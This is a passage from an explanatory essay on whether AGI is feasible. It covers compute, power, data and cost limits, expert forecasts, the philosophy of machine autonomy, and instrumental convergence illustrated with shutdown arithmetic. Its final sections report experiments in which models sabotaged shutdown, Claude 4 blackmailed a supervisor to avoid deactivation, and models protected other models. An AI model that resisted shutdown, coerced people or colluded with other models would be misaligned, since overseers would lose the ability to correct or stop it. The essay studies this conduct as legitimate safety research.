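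Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, replied within days. *Research POV* (2025), a summary by Together AI, the computing company where he also works, says that leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' calculating capacity, and that the figure is often below 10 per cent when models answer users. Fu adds that companies had trained the models of 2025 on older hardware, so nobody had yet seen what the newest clusters of more than 100,000 chips could do.

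Fu is probably right that there is room for improvement, but that room is limited. Raising utilisation from 20 to 100 per cent would provide five times the computing power and, under the formula above, reduce the prediction error $L$ by about 8 per cent. But prediction error is a poor guide to what a model can do. In the nine months after Dettmers wrote, the best score on ARC-AGI-3's unfamiliar games rose from almost nothing to 62.7 per cent on the standard software, so progress had not plateaued by then.

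Dettmers also sets a high bar for AGI, because he thinks it must include physical work. He still finds today's systems useful. In a later post he says that agents should write more than 90 per cent of code and text, and that an AI model produced over 95 per cent of the text of his essay on why AGI won't happen. When he and Fu appeared together on a podcast, they came to agree that AI's impact depends on how useful it is and how widely people adopt it, according to Turck's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026).

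### Electricity

If each of 100,000 chips needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the cluster draws 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 American homes use. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts that AI's share of US electricity will rise to about seven times its current level. The panel regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Companies can order new chips every year, but a power station or a long transmission line can take many years to approve and build.

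Some people doubt that power shortages will prevent AGI. Gwern's *'AI hardware' directory* lists a 2025 essay by Ho and colleagues whose title calls power "less of a bottleneck than you think". Simple arithmetic supports this view. A chip that costs $30,000 and draws 1.4 kilowatts uses about $6,000 of electricity in five years at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Paying twice that price for power would raise the combined cost of the chip and its electricity by only a sixth, so a company could afford expensive alternatives to the grid, such as on-site gas turbines. Power shortages seem more likely to delay AGI than to prevent it.

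### Training data

Text is harder to buy than computing power. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that the most efficient way to use extra computing power is to enlarge the model and its training data in equal proportion. The data needed then grows with the square root of the computing power, so 10,000 times the computing power requires 100 times the text. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the usable stock of public human text was about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued.

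*Will scaling work?*, a dialogue between a sceptic and a believer, contains a more pessimistic estimate. The sceptic thinks developers have 100,000 times less data than they need. He accepts that they can reuse text, add pictures and video, and find algorithms that learn more from each example, but he considers these one-off gains that can't keep up with exponential demand.

Developers' main response to the shortage of training data is to let models produce their own, but this works best for tasks that a program can grade. Dettmers sees a similar shortage in robotics, where he thinks data are too expensive to collect and the physical world has too many details. These problems would hold back robots that do physical work such as plumbing, but many definitions of AGI don't require that ability.

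### Money

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and the cost triples every year. It would reach $243 billion after five years and about $2.2 trillion after seven, roughly 2 per cent of the world's annual output. Growth at that rate can't last long. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series on AI and computing power, expects appreciable slowing from 2027. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* is more optimistic, arguing that more computing power and more research on algorithms will continue to drive progress until at least 2028, by which time AI systems may be able to speed up AI research themselves.

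Whether investors keep funding AI depends on what they earn from it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, some forecasters attribute high company valuations and the rush to build data centres to a bubble, while others expect better agents to bring in much more revenue without more staff. If there is a bubble and it bursts, the largest training runs might stop for years. But the chips and the published research would remain, and someone could resume the work later.

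Another risk for investors, according to Dettmers, is that small companies such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai have come close to the best models with far fewer resources. If rivals can catch up so cheaply, spending heavily to be first makes less commercial sense. But their progress also shows that the cost of reaching a given level of ability is falling, which makes AGI look more affordable.

### Do the limits reinforce one another?

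Each limit has a possible remedy, but the remedies might interfere with one another. Solomon Shalom Lijo calls this "compound infeasibility". For example, a developer who runs out of text can generate more with a model, but that uses more chips and electricity. Lijo combines the energy problem with three others: machines lack human development and culture, they generalise poorly from cause and effect in the physical world, and nobody has specified what it would mean to exceed human general intelligence. He concludes that current methods offer no plausible path to a machine that matches and exceeds people in less than ten years. He says he is not arguing that such a machine is impossible in principle.

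The strength of this argument depends on how closely the obstacles are connected. If four obstacles each had an independent 70 per cent chance of being overcome, the chance of overcoming all four would be 24 per cent. But one discovery could remove several at once. An algorithm that learned as much from a hundredth of the data would also need fewer chips, less power and less money, so the chance of overcoming all four could be close to 70 per cent.

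The human brain shows that much more efficient learning is physically possible. It runs on about 20 watts, and a child may hear only around 100 million words before adolescence, while developers train language models on trillions of tokens. Engineers may not be able to copy whatever makes brains so efficient, but the example suggests that today's shortages are limits on particular machines and methods rather than on intelligence itself. Lijo allows for this by naming results that would refute him, including a machine that learned from far fewer examples and one that applied old skills to new tasks without retraining.

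### Deliberate restraint

People can also decide not to build something they could build. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, for instance, but nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a human baby, and many countries forbid human reproductive cloning. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favour slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

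Frontier training is easier to restrict than most software development because it needs large numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can make, and buildings that draw as much power as a town. Restraint is still difficult because a country or company gains an advantage if it continues while its rivals stop. It would also become harder to enforce if better algorithms let people train dangerous systems on ordinary equipment.

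Unlike the other limits, restraint works only as long as people keep it up. If AGI never arrives because governments prevent it, its absence is no reason for them to relax the rules. A government that took its own success as proof that AGI was infeasible might remove the only thing preventing it.

### What forecasters expect

AI Impacts, a project that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. The corresponding date was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. AI Impacts collected the latest answers in December 2024, so they were nearly two years old when published.

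When AI Impacts asked when machines could automate every occupation, the even-odds date was 2098, more than half a century later than when it asked about every task. The two answers are hard to reconcile, since an occupation consists of tasks, and a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and questions may explain part of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a gap of more than 69 years in an earlier round.

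Survey results also depend on who is asked and how. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations to researchers who had published in leading venues, received replies from about 10 per cent, and analysed 1,580 responses. It suspects that its sample contains too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less. On the other hand, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

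Respondents to surveys on AI timelines each give only a few estimates, such as a 10 per cent chance of AGI by one year and a 50 per cent chance by another. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts then have to fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. If three people put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 10, 20 and 90 per cent, their average is 40 per cent but their median is 20, and either figure could appear in a headline as the experts' view.

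LEAP asked a stricter question in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that can do mainly non-physical work better than leading professionals. In every such occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

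The experts' answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance of AGI by 2050, because they put only half of their 80 per cent probability of AGI before then. People may misread 2050 as the date by which the experts think AGI is as likely as not. The experts' other figures imply about 20 per cent by 2039 and 60 per cent by 2065. These are approximations, because the medians for different questions may come from different people.

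It would be a worse mistake to treat the remaining 20 per cent as the probability that AGI is impossible. Most panellists might fail to agree by 2100 for any of these reasons:

- AGI arrives in 2110.
- A machine does everything required, but costs six times as much as human workers.
- It outperforms the best professionals in every field except one, such as psychotherapy.
- Panellists can't agree on whether it meets the definition.
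- A government forbids companies to sell it.
- A war or pandemic ends advanced research.
- No machine could ever do it.

Only the last of these means that AGI is impossible, so anyone who takes the others seriously must give it less than 20 per cent. The question also concerns what panellists will believe, and an expected share of opinion is not a probability. A candidate whom pollsters expect to get 40 per cent of the vote doesn't have a 40 per cent chance of winning. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after critics found an error in how it had handled a question about panellists' future judgments.

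Another much-quoted figure comes from a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, reports that 76 per cent of its 475 respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is a judgment about methods, so a researcher who expected someone to invent a better method next year and build AGI with it by 2035 could have given the same answer. The result is compatible with LEAP's 80 per cent, but it gives good reason to doubt forecasts that rely only on bigger models.

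### How many experts answer "never"?

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could name a year or tick "never", and a survey needs that second option to measure how many researchers think AGI will never exist. The median answers were around 2040 to 2050 for an even chance and 2075 for a 90 per cent chance.

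About 4 per cent of respondents ticked "never" for an even chance of AGI, and about one in six did so for a 90 per cent chance. The larger group may include people who expected AGI, since someone who was 85 per cent sure that it would arrive eventually should also have ticked "never" for 90 per cent. Müller and Bostrom told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so these answers are less likely than LEAP's remaining 20 per cent to reflect fear of a catastrophe. The share of sceptics among AI researchers at the time may well have been higher than these figures suggest, because some respondents had attended a conference on AGI, and people who consider AGI hopeless seldom go to such conferences.

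### The record of past forecasts

In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but by 1985 they couldn't. In 1958, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. They were right that a machine could do it, but it took almost four times as long as they expected, until Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997.

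More recent forecasts have often been too cautious. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts in the field how likely AI was to achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts 8.6 per cent (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). AI systems achieved it in July 2025.

LEAP's panellists came close to a similar mistake in 2026. They predicted the length of the longest software tasks that an AI model would complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by December. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos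 model.

Forecasts of AGI have also moved earlier. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) notes that the median forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a public prediction site, went from 2055 in January 2022 to 2033 in June 2025. A 22-year shift in less than four years suggests that the earlier forecasts were poor, but the later ones may be poor too. Forecasters can learn from predicting the results of a mathematics competition because they soon find out whether they were right. Nobody has a record of correctly predicting AGI, and success at predicting test results may not carry over to predicting when a machine will do every job.

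## Can a machine have goals of its own?

A machine that could do every job might still do each one only because someone told it to. It would then have operational autonomy but not self-determination, because its goals would not be its own. Milton Mueller holds that only living things have preferences, so he accuses believers in AGI of reading human motives into software.

The word "agent" adds to the confusion. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, finds a tension between the word's philosophical meanings and its use in computing, where it often implies neither subjective experience nor moral responsibility. Philosophers and biologists also disagree about what autonomy requires, and a language-model agent meets some of their standards but not others.

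### Giving oneself the law

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) traces "autonomy" to a Greek word that means giving oneself the law. Immanuel Kant took this literally. He thought people act autonomously when they act on a principle that their own reason recognises as binding on everyone, and not when they act on a desire. A shopkeeper who gives correct change because cheating would drive away customers is acting on her desire for money. If she does it because she sees that anyone in her position ought to be honest, she is following a law she has given herself.

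A language-model agent trained never to deceive customers isn't autonomous in Kant's sense, because its developers chose the rule. The agent can produce a good argument for honesty, but it could probably do that even if training had made it dishonest, so the argument doesn't show that reason governs its behaviour. Kant's standard is also a poor guide to danger. A machine that seized a power station because it wanted more electricity would be dangerous, but it wouldn't meet his standard because it would be acting on a desire.

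Some later philosophers dropped the universal law but still required reflection. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that autonomy depends on second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A smoker who craves a cigarette, for example, may also wish that she didn't. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) argues that a fully autonomous agent must set and revise its own goals, reflect critically on its values, and have worthwhile options to choose from. It borrows Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit whose only choice, whether to drink a drop of water now or later, doesn't let him direct his life.

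Formosa and colleagues conclude that current AI systems lack full autonomy, and compare them with people whose values come from oppressive upbringings. But nobody chooses their upbringing, so autonomy depends on whether a person can later question what it taught them. A language model can write a criticism of its instructions, but the way companies run these models today, doing so normally leaves its numerical settings unchanged. A system that kept training on its own conclusions could change its values, for better or worse.

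### Something at stake

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela used the word "autopoiesis", or self-production, for what distinguishes living things. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, explains it with a single cell, which keeps itself going in a loop:

1. Metabolism makes proteins, fats and the building blocks of genetic material.
2. These fold and assemble into working parts, such as enzymes and the cell's membrane, but only if the chemical conditions inside the cell are right.
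3. The membrane maintains those conditions by letting nutrients in and waste out.
4. The nutrients and enzymes keep the metabolism running.

The philosophers of biology Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio call this closure. Each part that channels the cell's chemistry depends on other parts that it helps to produce. If the loop stops, the cell dies, so events can be good or bad for the cell itself. Jaeger infers that staying alive is a goal that nobody gave the cell. When a bacterium swims towards food, it is acting on its own behalf.

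A language-model agent has nothing comparable at stake. It doesn't make or repair its chips, and its operators can store, erase and reload it without affecting how well it works. Jaeger accepts that software can have purposes and operational autonomy, meaning that it can select tasks without direct human intervention, but he argues that it always does so on behalf of a person or an organisation. He wants to rename AI "algorithmic mimicry". If AGI ever appears, he expects it to come from a biological laboratory. He considers it extremely unlikely that an autonomous AGI will escape human control.

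Jaeger and Mueller may well be right about how goals first appeared on Earth. Their account is less convincing as a test of whether a goal is one's own, because people pursue goals that endanger their own survival. Some go on hunger strike, and others ruin their health to finish a novel. Jaeger replies that most self-sacrifice benefits relatives or other members of the species, and that suicide is an exception that takes a lot of effort. But a novelist's goal is her own even if it does nothing for anyone's survival.

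A bacterium is autonomous on the biological account but falls far short of Frankfurt's standard. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) separates self-regulation from self-governance, and observes that a single-celled organism's reaction to light seems to depend entirely on its species, not on anything it has learned. A machine, by contrast, might reflect on its goals without being alive. So even if software has nothing at stake, it might still be able to revise its goals.

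### Autonomy as control

Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, begins with a more modest idea, that something is autonomous if it controls itself or some part of its own activity. It doesn't have to control everything that affects it. A footballer can't control the wind, but if she allows for it, she is still in control of her free kick. Wheeler takes from the philosopher Margaret Boden the idea that such control comes in degrees. A system has more of it to the extent that its behaviour depends on:

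- its own history, so that two identical systems come to behave differently after different experiences;
- mechanisms that arose within it rather than from a designer's plan, much as the shape of a flock arises from each bird adjusting to its neighbours;
- its own reflection, which lets it examine those mechanisms and change them.

A language-model agent does moderately well by these standards. The mechanisms it uses to draft a contract developed during training and were not written by an engineer. Two copies of the same model can act differently after a week at different companies if each keeps notes. An agent can also examine and revise its plans, though not usually its numerical settings. Russell and Norvig's AI textbook applies a similar test. As *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports it, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead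 of its own perception and learning.

Wheeler thinks the rebellious superintelligence that people fear would have to form its own life-plan and revise it in the light of experience. He suggests that engineers might be able to build such a machine, because revising a life-plan involves adding new beliefs, desires and values to those that govern behaviour. Some researchers think the brain does this by Bayesian inference, which AI systems already use to update probabilities when new evidence arrives.

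Bayesian inference explains new beliefs better than new values. Learning that pears grow well in her garden gives a woman a reason to plant a tree only if she already values something, such as fruit or the pleasure of growing it. A machine that acquired values by inference would have to derive them from values it already had, and the earliest of these would come from training. People may do much the same, starting from hunger and affection. If so, an outside origin doesn't by itself stop a goal from being one's own.

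### Agency by degrees

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. This definition doesn't require anything like human mental states, and it avoids the question of what makes a goal one's own. They grade autonomy from 0, for a system that acts only as its user dictates, to 5, for one that performs every task without oversight. A separate scale from 0 to 5 measures the complexity of a system's goals. An unsupervised robot that only cleaned a swimming pool would score high for autonomy but low for goal complexity.

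Kirgis and colleagues' research agents would score fairly high on both scales, because they broke one broad question into many smaller tasks and needed almost no help. The top grade for goals requires a system to interpret vague objectives and to generate its own goals without limit. Today's agents routinely interpret vague requests, but this falls far short of choosing their own goals.

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency along five dimensions and says that we cannot always tell which of two systems has more of it. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) also recommends using dimensions instead of a single definition. The table applies Dung's dimensions to a chatbot that only writes text and to an agent that can use software tools.

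| Dimension | What it measures | Chatbot | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Whether we can predict the system better by treating it as having goals | Some: accurate text prediction | More: it tries another route when one fails |
| Autonomy | Whether it can act without prompting, and how much it learns for itself | Low: it waits for each prompt | Higher: it can work for days after one instruction |
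| Efficacy | Whether it affects the world without people carrying out its suggestions | None: somebody has to act on its text | Some: it can send emails and change files, but not lift a box |
| Planning | How far ahead its decisions depend on one another | Mostly limited to its answer | Considerable: it divides a long job into stages |
| Intentionality | Whether it acts for reasons that it can reflect on and reject | Disputed | Disputed |

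An agent can score well on most of these dimensions while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it, but it still sets intermediate goals. If a manager asks it to book a hotel for 200 people, it may decide to find out which hotels have step-free access. Nobody gave it that goal, but it serves the manager's request. The main argument that AI could be dangerous without self-determination is about intermediate goals like this one.

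### Danger without self-determination

Some dangers don't require a machine to have goals of its own. Wheeler describes an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, then as a bicycle. About a second before impact, it determined that the car needed to brake hard, but the engineers had left the car without an automatic emergency brake.

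Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in 2008 that a machine could resist human control, the usual fear about AGI, without having anything like a will. Whatever goal an AI system has, it is more likely to achieve that goal if it keeps running, so staying in operation is a useful intermediate goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) quotes Stuart Russell's version, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the general idea instrumental convergence, because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, just as someone who wants to open a bakery and someone who wants to write an opera both have a use for money.

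Suppose an agent earns 1 for finishing a task and 0 if it doesn't. There is a probability $q$ that somebody will shut it down first. The agent can prevent this at a cost $c$, perhaps because copying itself to another computer takes time. Assume that it is a pure maximiser, which always chooses the action with the highest expected score. Its options are worth:

$$\text{Comply: } (1-q)\times 1 + q \times 0 = 1-q \qquad\qquad \text{Interfere: } 1-c$$

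The agent interferes with its shutdown whenever $c$, the payoff it loses by interfering, is less than $q$, the chance of shutdown. If $q$ is 0.10 and $c$ is 0.02, complying is worth 0.90 and interfering is worth 0.98, so the agent interferes. If $c$ rises to 0.15, interfering is worth only 0.85, so the agent complies.

Nothing in this calculation represents a wish to live. Suppose the last step of the task is for the agent to delete itself. The figures are the same, so the agent would still prevent an early shutdown, then finish the job and delete itself.

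By the same reasoning, a maximiser has grounds to stop people from changing its goal, because it would do worse on its present goal if it pursued another. Such a machine would be the opposite of self-determining, and it would be dangerous because it held too rigidly to a goal that somebody else had chosen.

Rules against machines that set their own goals would therefore miss part of the danger. Adewumi and colleagues describe three levels of autonomy: achieving set objectives, adapting to changes in the environment, and developing new objectives. They oppose letting AI reach the third level without responsible human oversight. But the agent in the example could interfere with its shutdown at either of the lower levels. They do consider autonomous weapons an existential threat even at the second level if nobody responsible oversees them.

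A developer could try to remove the incentive by also giving the agent a reward of $r$ for being shut down. Complying would then be worth $1-q+qr$, and the agent would interfere only if $c < q(1-r)$. If $r$ is 1, it can't gain by interfering. But if $r$ is even slightly above 1, it can gain by provoking people into shutting it down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that Soares and others studied this approach in 2015 and found that, at best, it makes an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

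### When the machine is unsure of its goal

In the example, the agent learns nothing about its goal from being shut down, so a shutdown is only an obstacle, like a power cut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that this changes if the agent is trying to benefit a person but doesn't know exactly what she wants. In their off-switch game, a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a game of incomplete information, because the human knows $U$ and the robot doesn't. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch the robot off.

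Suppose the robot is considering a non-refundable hotel booking. It believes the booking has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10.

- If it books at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it waits, a rational human will allow a good booking and stop a bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

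Waiting is best because the human's decision contains information that the robot lacks. In general, the advantage of waiting is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over everything the robot considers possible, weighted by probability. If the human always chooses correctly, $\Delta$ is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action might be good and might be bad.

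People make mistakes, however. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6-10e$, which is better than acting as long as $e$ is below 40 per cent. But if the robot were 99 per cent sure that the booking was good, it would wait only if she were wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot defers only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is.

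Sometimes we wouldn't want a machine to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer her an off switch. But an overconfident robot is a serious problem, because it will ignore a human who is right. Making the robot very unsure of everything isn't a good solution either, because it would be less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

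The result also depends on assumptions that may fail in practice. The robot must already be trying to benefit the human, which is much of what developers are trying to achieve. In the game, the robot can learn what she wants only from her decision about the off switch. If it could find out in another way, it might do better by disabling the switch, gathering the information and then deciding for itself. So uncertainty about the goal can make a machine accept correction, but doesn't guarantee it.

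### Mueller's objections

Mueller's charge of anthropomorphism is a good reply to stories about machines that resent their makers or want to rule. It doesn't refute instrumental convergence, because the shutdown calculation doesn't attribute human feelings to the machine. The calculation does assume that the machine compares possible futures and always picks the one with the highest expected score. Mueller could fairly say that people also read this behavior into software without checking.

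He also objects that a machine's objective always comes from people. This is true of today's agents, and it matters for deciding who is responsible for what they do. But people can choose an objective without approving of every way to achieve it. A manager might tell an agent to cut the company's storage bill, for example, and be horrified when it deletes the backups. The same reply applies to Jaeger's point that software always acts on someone's behalf, since an accountant also acts on behalf of her clients and can still ruin them.

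Mueller also objects that people correct misaligned systems through feedback. Developers do this all the time, and it works well when they notice the fault early and can undo the damage. It works less well when an agent has already transferred money to a fraudster. The objection also assumes that the system doesn't obstruct the correction, which is the point in dispute. In the shutdown example, $q$ is the probability that somebody stops the agent. More vigilant supervisors increase $q$, which gives a pure maximiser more reason to interfere, so they also have to raise $c$, for example by keeping the off switch on a separate system that the agent can't reach. Feedback is therefore a strong safeguard against agents that can't easily interfere with it, but it weakens as agents become more capable.

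Mueller argues on economic grounds that diminishing marginal returns would stop a maximiser. A hungry person values the first slice of pizza more than the sixth, and eventually another slice isn't worth the trouble of eating. Similarly, a machine that makes paperclips would stop once the next paperclip was worth less than it cost to make.

Whether this happens depends on the objective that people give the machine. Suppose the first paperclip adds 1/2 to the machine's score, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and making each one subtracts 0.01. The machine stops after six, because the seventh would add only about 0.008. If every paperclip adds 1 instead, each new one is worth as much as the last. Iron might become harder to find, but that would stop the machine only if its objective took account of the difficulty.

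Diminishing returns also don't remove the incentive to prevent a shutdown. The agent in the example gains nothing from finishing its task twice, yet it still interferes if $c < q$. Diminishing returns do weaken the incentive when most of the work is done. If the agent can gain only $s$ more, it interferes when $c < qs$. With a 10 per cent chance of shutdown and 0.01 left to gain, $c$ would have to be less than 0.001. Mueller's point is therefore useful advice for designers, who can give agents limited tasks and make them weigh costs, but it doesn't show that every maximiser will stop by itself.

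### Real systems need not be maximisers

The argument from instrumental convergence is much weaker for systems that don't choose actions by calculating expected value. Dung distinguishes goal-directed control, in which a system represents possible outcomes and works out which action has the highest expected value, from habitual control, in which it has learned what tends to work in each situation. A habitual system wouldn't work out that shutdown would stop it from finishing a task, but it could still learn to interfere with shutdown if similar behaviour had earned rewards in training.

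*Agency from a causal perspective* notes that satellite navigation systems and content recommendation programs are somewhat goal-directed but have no drive to preserve themselves. It adds that greater intelligence doesn't necessarily make a system pursue its goals more consistently. Current language models do express a desire for self-preservation, but this is weak evidence of a drive, because they were trained on text written by people who want to stay alive.

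The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested didn't behave like pure maximisers either. They left more than half of their budget unspent, which a maximiser trying to write the best possible paper wouldn't have done.

Developers have a commercial reason to train this weakness away, because customers want agents that don't give up. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes goal persistence as one measure of an agent's agency, meaning how far it keeps pursuing a goal by changing strategy when it meets obstacles. Persistence helps an agent get past a broken link or a missing file. But a shutdown is also an obstacle to finishing a task, so developers need to test whether an agent trained to persist will still stop when told to.

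## What have AI agents done that nobody asked for?

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether language models would allow themselves to be shut down. It instructed the models to allow a shutdown, gave them a series of maths problems, and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger one. In 100 runs per model, OpenAI's codex-mini failed to allow the shutdown 12 times, o3 failed 7 times and o4-mini once. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models in the test complied.

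Milton Mueller argues that the models resisted shutdown because their instructions conflicted. They had orders to solve the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop them from doing so. If he is right, a model told which order takes priority should stop resisting.

### Removing the conflict

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tests this idea on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version of the instructions. The test was stricter than Palisade's, which counted only successful sabotage as a failure. A run passed only if the model's very next step triggered the shutdown, so a model that first tried to save its answers failed.

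| What Gemini 2.5 Pro knew | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a shutdown until the warning appeared | 7% |
| A shutdown warning might come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the request comes after it has finished the task | 100% |

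When the model failed despite the advance notice, it wrote that it had to finish the task or at least keep its progress. In 89 per cent of those failures, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the real puzzle.

The last two rows are the most informative because a model with a drive to survive should have resisted most when it faced replacement, and should also have resisted after finishing its work. Gemini did neither. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions. Google DeepMind concludes that the original test is better evidence that unclear instructions can lead to accidental harm than that models have an agenda of their own.

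A perfect score in 1,000 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million shutdowns. The result also depended on the wording of the instructions. When the researchers tried Palisade's own clarified version, it worked less well than theirs.

Palisade's later study of thirteen models had more mixed results. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs when they were not told to comply. With an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4, a newer model than the Grok in the first test. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 per cent of runs after Palisade told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

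Thorstad, a philosopher, thinks this is weak support for fears of catastrophe, because it was a single task, the models had no opportunity to do serious harm, and most of the resistance came from one model. He adds that DeepMind's clearer instructions eliminated the resistance. But DeepMind didn't test Grok 4, the model that resisted most, so nobody knows whether those instructions would have worked on it.

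Another objection, from a commenter on DeepMind's post, was that the models may recognise that a shutdown would stop them from finishing, but prioritise explicit instructions. If so, developers could fix the problems they foresaw by adding instructions, but they couldn't foresee every harmful shortcut. One of the researchers replied that the results require only a model that is trying to finish its current task.

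These two explanations are more similar than they seem, because neither involves a wish to live. Instrumental convergence predicts resistance during the task and none afterwards, which is roughly what happened. So Mueller is probably right about the cause, but that isn't very comforting, because people often give conflicting instructions without noticing.

### Blackmail and loyalty

Other experiments have given models an opportunity to do harm. In one by Lynch and colleagues, which Thorstad describes, Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

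*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) points out that the scenarios in the 16-model study made harmful action the only way for a model to protect its goal. The study may therefore have measured problem-solving in a contrived situation. Some models also justified their actions as good for the organisation rather than for themselves.

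Researchers at the University of California found that models also act to preserve other models, according to Fortune (2026). They speculate that the models may be copying the human habit of protecting others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. The finding doesn't support the idea of a selfish survival drive, because a model that protects another model isn't protecting itself. It does suggest that developers should be careful about using one model to supervise another.

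### How strong is the experimental evidence?

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies to see how well they support fears of loss of control, a state in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. The reviewers looked for evidence of eight properties that theorists consider necessary for an AI system to seek power and resist correction. Some studies covered more than one property, so there were 25 assessments.

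Three of the authors independently rated each assessment on three kinds of validity:

- Construct validity is whether a test measures what it claims to measure. A model that recognises a test question may know that someone is testing it, or it may just have seen the question in its training data.
- Content validity is whether a test covers the whole property. The studies of self-preservation, for example, covered only sudden crises and left out slower strategies such as gathering resources.
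- External validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment.

Each rating was "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", decided by majority view. A single "insufficient" made the evidence "speculative". Otherwise, a study with mostly "proceed with caution" ratings made the property "weakly plausible" if it found the property and "weakly implausible" if it didn't. A study with at least two "reasonable" ratings could make the property "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". The authors then combined the results for each property.

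| Property | Meaning | Assessments | Overall judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Carrying out plans without help | 3 for | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 1 for, 1 against | Speculative |
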